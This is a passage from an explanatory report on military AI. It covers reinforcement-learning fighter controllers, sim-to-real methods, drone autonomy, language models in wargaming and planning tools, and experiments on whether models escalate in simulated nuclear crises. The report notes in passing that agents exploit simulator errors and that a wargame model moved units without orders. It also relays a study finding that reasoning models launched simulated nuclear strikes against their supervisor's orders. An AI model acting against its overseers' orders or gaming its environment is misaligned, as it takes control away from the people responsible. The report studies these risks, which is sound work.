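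The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That is far more work than copying a finished controller from a game into a jet would take.

The agent flew defensively at first and then nose to nose with the F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their closing speed. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the 310th Space Wing.

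The Air Force did not say who won. Hefron cited classification, and told Breaking Defense that the question "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing. His answer is reasonable for a programme about safety and trust, but it leaves outsiders with no real win rate to compare with the simulated one, so they can't tell how well the controllers fought in real flight. They can still conclude that controllers trained in simulation flew a fighter safely at close quarters with a human opponent, which nobody had done before, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

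The conditions were also easier than in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, says the X-62A tests still lacked real sensors, contested surroundings, uncooperative opponents, and any mission beyond air-to-air combat.

### Closing the simulation-to-reality gap

A simulator calculates each next state of the world as

s′ = f(s, a; ξ),

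where s is the current state, a is the action, and ξ stands for numbers such as the aircraft's weight, its engine's thrust and the delay before a command takes effect. The real aircraft has different values of ξ, and it also has behaviour that no term in f describes. Small errors can matter a great deal at fighter speeds. At the closing speed of the X-62A tests, an unmodelled delay of a tenth of a second puts the other aircraft about 54 metres from where the controller expects it. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because agents exploit a simulator's errors, as the box-surfing hide-and-seek agents did.

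Engineers can randomise the simulator by drawing new values of ξ for every practice fight and training the controller to do well on average. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one controller wins 90% of its fights at full engine power but only 40% when the engine is slightly weak, while a more cautious one wins 75% either way. Training only at full power selects the first. If half the practice fights use the weak engine, the first averages 65%, so training selects the cautious one. If the real engine is slightly weak, the cautious controller still wins 75% of its fights instead of 40%, but its win rate is 15 percentage points lower than the first controller's if the engine is at full power. Randomising also doesn't prepare the controller for effects that the designers left out of the simulator.

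Another remedy is to fit the simulator to flight data. Engineers record real flights and choose the ξ that minimises the total squared error,

Σ ‖ s(t+1) − f(s(t), a(t); ξ) ‖²,

between what the aircraft did and what the simulator predicted. If no value of ξ fits well, they can train a separate correction and add it to f. The corrected simulator is reliable only near the conditions that somebody has actually flown, which is a problem for combat, where the most important conditions are the ones test pilots avoid.

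Engineers can also limit the controller's authority so that its mistakes matter less. Conventional code can refuse any command that would overstress the wings or take the aircraft below a set height, and a pilot can switch the controller off. In BVR Sim, the trained controller only sends requests to an autopilot, which provides some of the same protection. These measures let people test a controller they don't yet trust, though they don't make it fight better.

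Drone racing researchers have published the kind of measurements that the fighter programmes have kept secret. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* on Swift, a small racing drone with a camera and an onboard computer. They trained its controller in simulation in under an hour on a desktop machine. Then they flew it on the real track, recorded the simulator's errors, and fitted two corrections, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its position and one for forces that the physics model had missed. After further training in the corrected simulator, Swift raced three human champions through a course of seven gates.

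Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Its controller received no information about the other drone, which probably explains some of the collisions. It also knew the course in advance and relied on the track looking the way it had during development. So the remedies can take a controller from a simulator to championship level in the real world, at least where engineers can measure that world beforehand, which is much harder when it includes an enemy pilot.

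### Real sensors and ordinary fighters

Sweden has tested a similar approach at longer range. On 28 May 2025, a Gripen E fighter made the first of three flights with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, according to Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025). Helsing (2025) says Centaur uses self-play reinforcement learning. Centaur took control of the jet over the Baltic Sea, manoeuvred against another Gripen beyond visual range, and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot.

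Saab, which builds the Gripen, announced its own AI agents on 3 November 2026. Kolibowski (2026), in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*, reports that the agents use "various AI techniques" for tactical decisions, so reinforcement learning may be only one of them. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they were trained in simulation and have flown the jet autonomously in beyond-visual-range trials.

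In the United States, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School helped Lockheed Martin train an agent to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions followed by more than 100 test points on the X-62A. When the agent behaved unexpectedly in flight, engineers reproduced the behaviour in the simulator and sent a correction within hours. The company calls the transfer from simulator to aircraft "robust" but doesn't say how many missiles the agent would have evaded. The Aviationist (2026) found it unclear whether the flights alternated with retraining or followed a single sequence. If the agent needed correction after every flight, it did not transfer very well.

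Another set of X-62A flights, which Lockheed Martin announced in August 2026, filled one of the gaps on the test pilot's list. In earlier tests the agent had been given its target data. This time an infrared sensor pod tracked a live T-38 jet and passed the data to the agent, which steered into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights, but not the number of failed attempts. Each intercept ended once the aircraft was well positioned, without a shot. The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School ran the work as part of two test programmes, Have Heat and Have Holidays. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits its users had set. In The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled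 Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the school's dean for research said the work would help it "test advanced autonomy faster".

A less dramatic result from the summer of 2026 may be more important than the X-62A's because it involved a standard F-16, a jet in wide use, while there is only one X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown the F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had fitted a kit that connects to the jet's controls and sensors, without having to alter its core software. The pilot flips a switch to hand over control or take it back. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and deserve trust in real war.

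Companies still announce simulator victories. In September 2026, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026), Centaur repeatedly beat human pilots in simulated fights while controlling the CA-1 Europa, Helsing's planned pilotless jet. The aircraft is expected to first fly in 2027, and until then this result deserves the same caution as Heron's 5–0 win.

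### Pilotless wingmen and swarms

The most obvious aircraft for a learned fighter controller is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a pilotless jet that accompanies crewed fighters. As of 2024, the US Air Force expected to field more than a thousand CCAs within a decade. The two leading prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, separate basic flight control from the mission software, which determines where the aircraft goes and what it does there. In February 2026, the Air Force said it had put mission software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A.

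According to The Aviationist, the current aircraft taxi, take off, patrol along preset waypoints, return and land on their own, and would release weapons as part of a task that people have given them. Conventional code has handled most of this on other drones for years. Only a later generation would evade missiles without help. Shield AI says that its software uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so it is unclear how much of the YFQ-44A's behaviour came from a simulator.

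Lockheed Martin intends to link the X-62A work to pilotless aircraft. In Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the head of its Skunk Works division said that agents from the X-62A could move to fully pilotless aircraft, and that going straight to highly autonomous aircraft without such intermediate steps was "highly unlikely" to succeed. Lockheed Martin has a commercial interest in those steps, but the 100,000 lines of changed code support the claim.

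*Flight of the Valkyrie* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that Airbus and the American company Kratos have flown their pilotless combat aircraft, the U740 Valkyrie, in Europe, with a rocket-assisted launch from a rail. That flight tested the airframe. An aircraft can get through a first flight on preset waypoints and an ordinary autopilot, so news of such a flight is not evidence of learned control.

Drone swarms also often depend less on learning than they appear to. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds will flock convincingly if each one avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' direction and stays near them. Engineers have used variations on those rules ever since. In 2018 a Hungarian team led by Gábor Vásárhelyi flew 30 drones as a flock around obstacles. People wrote the drones' rules, and an automatic search in a simulator tuned the numbers in them, such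 as how strongly a drone should react to a close neighbour. This method falls between conventional code and a learned controller, and it did not involve training an agent to fight.

Drone swarms have been used in combat on a small scale. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than 100 operations, typically with one scouting drone and two that dropped bombs. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated with one another to determine which would strike and when. Dividing up a job like this is a scheduling problem, which programmers were solving long before reinforcement learning became practical.

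### Guidance that didn't come from combat games

In Ukraine, radio jamming created the pressure for autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees and buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame, and a conventional flight controller keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the pilot loses the video.

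Many of these systems contain a neural network that recognises vehicles or people in images. It was trained on photographs and video frames that people had labelled, not by fighting simulated battles against an opponent and being rewarded for winning. Some developers add computer-generated images to their training sets, which is also a use of simulation, but a very different one from AlphaDogfight. The training of Ukraine's human drone pilots is closer to AlphaDogfight, since many of them learn to fly on computer simulators.

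The practical effect seems to be large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation in the final approach raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Those figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for easier targets. Even if the true gain is half as big, it comes from drones that soldiers use in battle, and none of the fighter programmes has a comparable result.

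Armed forces had autonomous weapons, or something close to them, decades before an agent won a simulated dogfight. Besides the automatic guns on warships, there was the American Maverick missile, in service since 1972, which let a pilot lock its television camera onto a target and then turn away. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, selects its own targets by circling over an area, detecting radars by their emissions and diving on them. Neither the Maverick nor the Harpy needed a learned controller.

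The simulator route therefore explains most of what AI has achieved in piloting test fighters, but very little of the autonomy in weapons that armed forces now use. Secret programmes, or a CCA that enters service with a learned controller, could change that estimate. Autonomous weapons could also spread without relying on combat games. A drone that follows the target its pilot marked is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person selected the target. It would become one if its maker let the recognition network choose a target after the link fails, which may take little more than a software update.

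## Language models in military wargames and planning tools

The controllers that fly test aircraft don't process language, but most of the work in a headquarters or a political wargame is reading and writing. Language models can do both, so they can be used in wargames where players may propose anything a government or a general could really do. Earlier software was little used in such games. The US armed forces are now putting these models into their wargaming and planning tools, and the suppliers claim large savings in time.

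### One turn of a game

Snow Globe, an open-source program from 2024, shows the basic design clearly, though its language models are long out of date. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Hogan and Brennen built it at IQT Labs, part of an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies.

Each player is a language model with a persona, which is a short written description of the role. Another model, called the control, acts as umpire. The program keeps a history, an ordered list of everything the players and the umpire have written. The models have no memory between turns, so the program puts the history into every prompt. To hide information from one side, the program gives that side an incomplete history, much as a Kriegsspiel umpire kept some blocks off the map.

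In symbols, one turn of a two-player game is

a₁ = M(H, p₁, q) and a₂ = M(H, p₂, q),

o = M(H, a₁, a₂, r),

H ← H + a₁ + a₂ + o.

M is the language model, H is the history, p₁ and p₂ are the personas, a₁ and a₂ are the players' plans, and o is the outcome. In Snow Globe, q is the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" and r is the instruction for the umpire to weave the plans into "a cohesive narrative" of the next month. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same inputs give a different story each time.

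One of the example games involves two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which have ten and eight nuclear weapons respectively. Azuristan's border province of Tyriana, where most people are ethnic Crimsonians, declares independence and asks Crimsonia for help. In this run, both leaders have personas with instructions to avoid war at all costs. The President of Azuristan proposes talks, money for the province and more troops on the border. Without seeing that plan, the Premier of Crimsonia offers Tyriana support, suggests mediation and holds the army back.

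The umpire receives both plans and writes a month of events. Talks begin, foreign governments threaten sanctions, and several Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan. Neither player planned the defections. The umpire generated them because Hogan and Brennen had added "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions. The program then adds the plans and the outcome to the history, and the next turn starts from there.

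A person can take over any of these roles through a web page. An officer can play against a model, or lead a team of model advisers with different personas and combine their answers into one. Snow Globe also runs on a gaming laptop, so people who can't send their scenarios to an outside company can still use it.

To test whether personas affected the outcome, Hogan and Brennen simulated the crisis 20 times with each of three pairings. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two "doves", 4 runs with a dove and a "hawk", and 14 runs with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the increase to 14 is too large to be. However, the hawks were instructed to pursue their goal "even if it requires starting a war", so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. Other researchers have directly tested whether models behave like real leaders in a crisis.

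The umpire is the weakest part of the design. Its poor rulings usually repeated the previous turn or included plans that no player had made. Hogan and Brennen argue that some invention is necessary, since an umpire that added nothing could never produce a riot or a defection. That is reasonable for a political game, but invention works much less well when the umpire must decide whether a missile had the range to reach a ship. Snow Globe doesn't cover games that depend on exact positions on a map.

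NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran into a similar problem in November 2025, when it tried language models in every role of a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that a game played entirely by AI had "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". The models followed the rules much better after staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, though the centre gave no figures.

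### GenWar: giving the losses to a simulator

Another remedy is to have a combat simulation, rather than the language model, determine who won. APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the arena for AlphaDogfight, has connected language models to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a combat simulation widely used across the US military.

Suppose a player types, "Keep the enemy destroyers out of the strait tonight." The language model has to turn this into instructions that AFSIM can run, specifying which ships to send, where, how fast, and when they may fire. AFSIM then runs the engagement, the language model writes a report of the results, and the players decide what to do next.

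Analysts can inspect and repeat AFSIM's calculations, which they can't do with a story. But the language model can mistranslate the orders it gives AFSIM. If it translates "keep out" as "sink on sight", AFSIM will simulate the wrong battle, however precise its calculations. Someone who knows AFSIM might catch the mistake in the translated orders. On its *GenWar Sim* page, however, Johns Hopkins APL offers the tool to "even novice users", who are the least likely to notice.

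In its first test, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) examined whether a language model could do the job of an analyst who writes a plan, codes it into the AFSIM simulation framework and studies the results. The game had two friendly players and one enemy, and a person or a language model could play any of the three. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) called the answer "a resounding yes", but its only measured result was that the team could set up a new scenario in less than two weeks. The team hoped to cut the time for a whole wargame from months to a few days but had not yet done so.

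The work has since grown into GenWar Lab, which Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced that October. One of its tools, GenWar TTX, is for tabletop exercises in which senior officials question AI advisers and face AI versions of enemy leaders. Its developers want to run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" and look for patterns. The other, GenWar Sim, is the link to AFSIM. When the lab was announced, people described the moves and the software ran them. AI players that propose and test their own moves were still to come.

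GenWar Sim returns a ruling in about a minute, compared with months for older methods, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage. Kelly Diaz, a programme manager at the lab, said in the same interview that the long studies work at "a much different level of detail" and that GenWar won't replace them. Diaz sees the benefit as better-informed discussion among participants. Players can see a result, decide it looks wrong, rewind and try something else.

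Diaz's colleague Kevin Mather said that how well a language model can imitate a real adversary is "the much harder question". The lab hadn't settled that question or the easier one of whether a model can imitate an American officer playing the adversary. Even a model that did this perfectly would only be as good as the people who now play the enemy.

### WarMatrix

With WarMatrix, the US Air Force is attempting something similar for whole campaigns. Large wargames take six months to a year to prepare and weeks to play, and each plays out the war only once. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) quotes Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, who in January called this a "'Monte Carlo' of one", a reference to studies that run a model many times with random variations. WarMatrix is supposed to let the Air Force prepare games quickly and replay parts of them while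 the players are still in the room.

WarMatrix, the U.S. Air Force's AI-enabled wargaming system, had its first real use in GE 26, a two-week wargame in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part, including Pacific commanders and allied planners, and completed more than six moves of 24 game hours each, according to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). The findings went to the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff to inform decisions on what forces to build.

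According to the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* slides, the first version holds data on 22,000 platforms, accepts a commander's intent in ordinary language, checks whether a plan is physically possible, and uses AFSIM to calculate every engagement. AI-generated courses of action and a mode in which a user plays against an AI appear instead on a roadmap of development work that runs to 2032.

Air Force statements differ on who decides the results. Lawhead said the system could adjudicate "instead of humans", while the account of GE 26 describes human judgement as "central to planning and adjudication". Both could be true if AFSIM calculates the results of combat and people decide everything else, such as whether an ally stays in the war. The Air Force did not say how often the umpires overruled the software, which would be more informative than either statement.

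The slides also credit WarMatrix with cutting the time to develop a wargame or an operational plan by 70–80%, but give no method of measurement. The baseline is also uncertain, because Lawhead spoke of six months to a year, while the slides give 12 to 18 months for a traditional wargame. The cut would leave about five weeks to three and a half months on Lawhead's figures, or about two and a half to five and a half months on the slides'. Either would be a real improvement, but still far longer than the "hours rather than months" that Code Metal (2026), the company that built the platform with the Air Force, promises for developing and evaluating courses of action.

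In August 2026, Code Metal won an $80 million agreement to develop WarMatrix further, after $17 million for the first usable version. Fore (2026) reported in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* that WarMatrix is expected to take days instead of months. The company specializes in translating old software into new forms and proving mathematically that it still behaves the same way. This is useful for a simulation that the military has spent decades testing, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate, since a faithful copy of AFSIM would keep its mistakes.

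The U.S. Air Force set out its longer-term ambitions most clearly in a November 2025 request for information to industry, *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design*. It wanted simulation at up to 10,000 times real time, fast enough to run a 24-hour move in about nine seconds. It also wanted simulated enemies trained by reinforcement learning, ranked courses of action with risk assessments, and language models that draft tasking orders from the plan a commander selects. The simulation would pause at turning points and show the commander a summary of "millions of possible branches". People could override the adjudication, and the system would log every ruling.

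The Navy has been less eager to give AI a central role. Its Naval War College recently ran Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe conventional modelling and simulation as "the heartbeat of the adjudication process". They tried AI tools only for analysing the game as it was played. Two officers studying at the college spent more than 300 hours writing a classified AI tool that estimates how likely different plans are to succeed, but the U.S. Naval War College (2026) released no results. In September the college held what it calls the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming.

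### Generating courses of action

A commander might ask staff for three plans. Bob Chalmers, technical lead of APL's first project, imagines an AI doing the same job "over thousands of variations instead of a few".

Software can do this in stages. It collects the mission, the available forces and the limits on them, and a language model helps by extracting these from documents. The program then generates candidate plans, discards any that break a limit, such as an aircraft that would run out of fuel, and runs the rest through a simulation. Finally it ranks them with a formula such as

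score = 0.5 × success − 0.3 × losses − 0.2 × time,

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Take two made-up plans. The bold one has success 0.8, losses 0.5 and time 0.5, which gives 0.15. The cautious one has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives 0.19, so it comes first. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, however, the bold plan wins by 0.41 to 0.36. Whoever sets the weights has made much of the decision before the commander sees the list.

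In a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025, an AI system produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed. Richards and Arrington (2026) point out in *The Machine Staff* that the 97% figure came from a single vendor, which had cleaned the data and translated the written material before the software received the problem. The AI system's time therefore leaves out much of the vendor's work.

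"Viable" was also a modest standard, meaning roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Computers have been good at checking such limits for decades. A viable plan could still fail against an enemy who was trying to disrupt it. A commander also needs only one plan that works. If each human plan independently has a 48% chance of being viable, three plans give an 86% chance that at least one is. One operator called the AI's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

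An earlier Air Force experiment was less successful. Breaking Defense reported in September 2025 that, according to Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, the AI generated plans within seconds but not all of them were viable. Better software, better-prepared data or both may explain the later improvement.

The US Army's staff college tested a language model in a complete planning exercise on 12 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by two instructors and four students, gives an unusually detailed account. Thirty-two officers planned a campaign in the Pacific and then played it out, with the model as umpire. The officers gave the model the scenario, the relevant doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities instead of linking it to a combat simulation. They also gave it a lettered grid, because language models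 are poor at judging positions on a map. Each turn the model returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words with losses, fuel stocks and new positions, and the officers spent about a minute checking it.

The two AI-assisted groups completed a total of nine turns in under three hours, while other teams working by hand completed one or two. The article reports a fivefold gain. But if the two groups played separately, each completed four or five turns, a little over twice as many as a team that completed two.

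The article also counts the nine turns as worth 900, because the model reported hundreds of random trials within each turn. That is unjustified, because repeating the trials shows how luck might change one exchange of missiles, but not what the officers would have decided next. A better result came in the sixth turn, when the model spotted that a staging base was short of fuel, which the supply planners had missed.

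The officers also had to correct the model repeatedly. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, so they raised the enemy's lethality by hand. They had to forbid it from moving supply units without orders. When the record of the game grew too long for the model to process, they had to brief it again. Earlier versions had favoured the American side, which the article calls "unacceptable Blue bias". Experienced officers can catch such errors when they already have a rough idea of the right answer, but they are less likely to have one in a war unlike any they have studied.

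### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

Thunderforge is a US military project to bring language models into the headquarters that would run a war in the Pacific or Europe. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI leads the work, using a language model from Microsoft and software from Anduril, a weapons company. Thunderforge's intended uses include "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", according to the announcement quoted by Defense One (2025).

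Each AI agent in Thunderforge examines a plan from the viewpoint of one part of the force and looks for weaknesses the planners have missed. The system then combines the agents' comments. The finished version is also meant to run military simulations. Scale AI describes the human role as "on the loop", meaning that planners judge the options the system offers instead of directing each step.

US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in its Pacific Sentry exercise in June 2025. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which excerpts an IEEE Spectrum article, includes a warning from Bryce Goodman, who led the project for the Defense Innovation Unit. He says a language model might present a convincing plan that, on closer inspection, sends a warship through the middle of Australia. A simulator with a map would reject that route, but it would be less help with a physically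 possible plan based on a bad guess about what the enemy wants.

The main evidence that Thunderforge works is a test in which planning teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), a news summary that also promotes a Scale AI eBook, attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. A comparison with control groups is the right kind of test, and a gain of this size is believable, but outsiders can't check the result without the tester's name, the number of teams or the grading method.

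Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to compress "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The original claim covered only mission analysis, an early step in planning in which a staff works out what its orders require and what it has to work with. If that step takes a quarter of the total planning time, making it 36% shorter saves 9% overall.

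The same arithmetic limits every claim in this field. If a task takes up a fraction f of the work and software makes it s times faster, the total time falls to

(1 − f) + f ÷ s

of what it was. Suppose drafting courses of action takes a fifth of a staff's planning time, and software makes it 19 times faster, as at Nellis. The total falls to 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.81, a saving of 19%. Checking the software's output then eats into that saving. To its credit, Scale AI has itself called for every major US wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it.

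If the savings are real, headquarters could need fewer people. Richards and Arrington want smaller staffs, which could disperse more easily and give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. They also warn that a small staff copes badly when it loses a network link or a key officer, and suggest trying the idea in one headquarters first. Though still a proposal, this is a more concrete way for planning software to affect a war than any change in who decides to fire.

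### China and Russia

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has a strong reason to seek experience in simulation. Its interest in simulation predates language models. In 2017, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human players 7–1 at a national wargaming contest.

The best-known recent example is a simulated commander at the PLA National Defence University's Joint Operations College. The *South China Morning Post* reported in June 2024 that Jia Chenxing and colleagues built it because large computer wargames need a supreme commander, and real commanders rarely have time to take part. The researchers gave it the personality of a calm, experienced strategist, which they can adjust. They also limited its memory to imitate human forgetfulness, so it discards some knowledge when the memory is full. The simulated commander is used only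 in the laboratory because Chinese doctrine reserves command of the armed forces for the Communist Party.

The newspaper had reported in January 2024 on another PLA-linked team, which connected a military AI to commercial language models from Baidu and iFlytek. In one test, the researchers described the 2011 American intervention in Libya and asked Baidu's model to predict the next US move. Baidu said it had no partnership with the researchers. The model's training text probably included accounts of the intervention, so a correct prediction may have come partly from those accounts.

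Chinese researchers also make claims about speed. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team said human planners would have needed 48 hours. That is about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for a person to plan a battle, so either the assessments were very shallow or the human figure was a guess. These projects show that Chinese researchers want much the same tools as the Americans do, but research papers are weak evidence of what PLA commanders use.

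Russia inherited a more mathematical approach from the Soviet Union. Reach, Kilambi and Cozad of RAND described it in 2020 in *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means*. In its simplest form, planners give each type of weapon a quality score and compare the totals:

ratio = Σ nᵢkᵢ ÷ Σ mⱼkⱼ,

where n and m are the numbers of each weapon on the two sides and k is its score. With made-up scores, 100 tanks rated 1.0 and 50 rated 0.6 add up to 130. Against 80 tanks rated 1.3, which add up to 104, the ratio is 1.25. Planners can then ask whether that is enough for an attack. A spreadsheet can do this, and neither a spreadsheet nor a supercomputer can tell from the ratio whether the defenders will fight. Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 showed how much that can matter.

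There is much less public evidence of language models in Russian wargames. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, October 2026) lists an investigation called *Little Wars: How Generals Plan Combat Operations by Playing Games*, by the Dossier Center, a group founded by the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Generals have used wargames to plan operations since Kriegsspiel, so their use of wargames is not in itself evidence that they use AI.

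## Experiments on whether language models escalate in simulated crises

A language model that drafts a commander's options or plays an enemy president could push a crisis towards war if it tends to favour force. Since 2024, researchers have tested for this by putting language models in charge of countries in imaginary crises and recording how far they escalate to more threatening or violent actions. The results vary widely. In one tournament the models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, while in another test the models recommended using them in fewer than 2% of answers. Both tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so much of the difference must come from how the researchers set up the crises.

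### The first tests

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested five language models, each in simulations where eight copies of the same model controlled eight invented nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

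GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and discourages harmful answers, was the most violent and least predictable of the five models. New Scientist reported that it explained one of its decisions by reproducing the opening text of the first *Star Wars* film. Science fiction from a model's training text can therefore appear in its wargame responses, but a nonsensical explanation is poor evidence of why the model acted as it did.

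*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which most later tests do not do. In the study, 214 national security experts played through an imagined crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and language models answered the same questions. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, unlike Snow Globe's "hawk" persona, which included an instruction to accept war.

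All these models are long out of date. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason through a problem before answering. According to Fujimoto and Benz, this reasoning didn't remove the danger, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

### A nuclear tournament

The most detailed experiment so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta has 347 warheads but a much larger army. Payne based them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

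On each turn, a model first writes an assessment of the situation and of its opponent's credibility. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces what it will do (the signal) and chooses what it will actually do (the action), which may differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time.

The actions come from an escalation ladder, a ranked list of steps from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The American strategist Herman Kahn published a ladder with 44 rungs in 1965, and Payne's has 30. Eight are concessions, one returns all forces to where they started, eleven are forms of non-nuclear pressure or war, and ten involve nuclear weapons. Each rung has a numerical value: −15 for a ceasefire proposal, 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike (one on a military target in the battle area), 850 for a threat to destroy major cities,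 and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models receive the descriptions but not the values.

Payne also added accidents. A nuclear-level action has a 5–15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder than the model chose. The side that had the accident is told about it, but its opponent sees only the more violent action.

The two sides compete for territory. Leaving out some adjustments, Alpha's gain in a turn is

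k × (a − b),

where a and b are the values of Alpha's and Beta's actions and k is a constant. Suppose Beta launches a full-scale conventional assault. If Alpha proposes a ceasefire, the gap is 95 points in Beta's favour. If Alpha answers with its own assault, the gap is zero, and if it fires a tactical nuclear weapon, the gap is 370 points in Alpha's favour. A large enough lead wins the game outright. Escalation does have costs, because heavy fighting destroys both sides' forces, but victory depends on territory and the score takes no account of the dead.

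Payne's own table gives the share of games in which each model reached four thresholds:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one appearance accounts for about seven percentage points of a model's results. At least one side signalled a nuclear threat in all 21 games. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Later accounts don't always match these figures. Panda and Reddie, for example, write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but in Payne's paper that is the share in which both sides did.

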